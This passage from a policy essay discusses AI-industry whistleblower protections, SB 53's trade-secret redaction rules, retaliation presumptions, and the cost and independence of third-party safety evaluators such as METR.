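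To answer the false accusation, the company needs someone independent to read both the first score and the correction. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a suitable method, in which the developer makes a definite safety claim and the evaluators try to verify or falsify it. Here the claim might be that the system card reports every final result of the virus tests. The tester would still deserve protection, because she had reasonable cause for her mistaken belief.

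### Trade secrets, false reports and cost

Companies worry that more channels mean more leaks. Anthropic says some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of training. SB 53 deals with this sensibly for published documents. A developer may remove trade secrets, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could later check whether a redaction protected a trade secret or hid an embarrassing result. Some redactions will do both, and no rule can settle those cases in advance.

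An employee who expects dismissal might also file a weak report to gain protection. The laws reduce this danger by requiring a reasonable belief and letting the employer prove it had other grounds for its action, and the federal bill offers no cash reward for reporting. Gitau and colleagues would have courts presume retaliation if a company acts against someone within 90 days of a report. That would help honest employees whose managers conceal their motives, but also make a tactical report more tempting. Companies could rebut the presumption, so those that document performance problems as they arise would have less to fear.

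Cost is a weak objection from the largest labs, given what OpenAI was already spending to search its old records for incidents. It is harder to find enough qualified evaluators and pay them without making them dependent on the labs. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money". Most evaluators are small nonprofits, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If a lab pays its evaluator, the evaluator could lose its next contract by writing a harsh report. A compulsory levy on all large developers, with a public body assigning the evaluators, would remove much of that pressure, but neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's current arrangement works that way.
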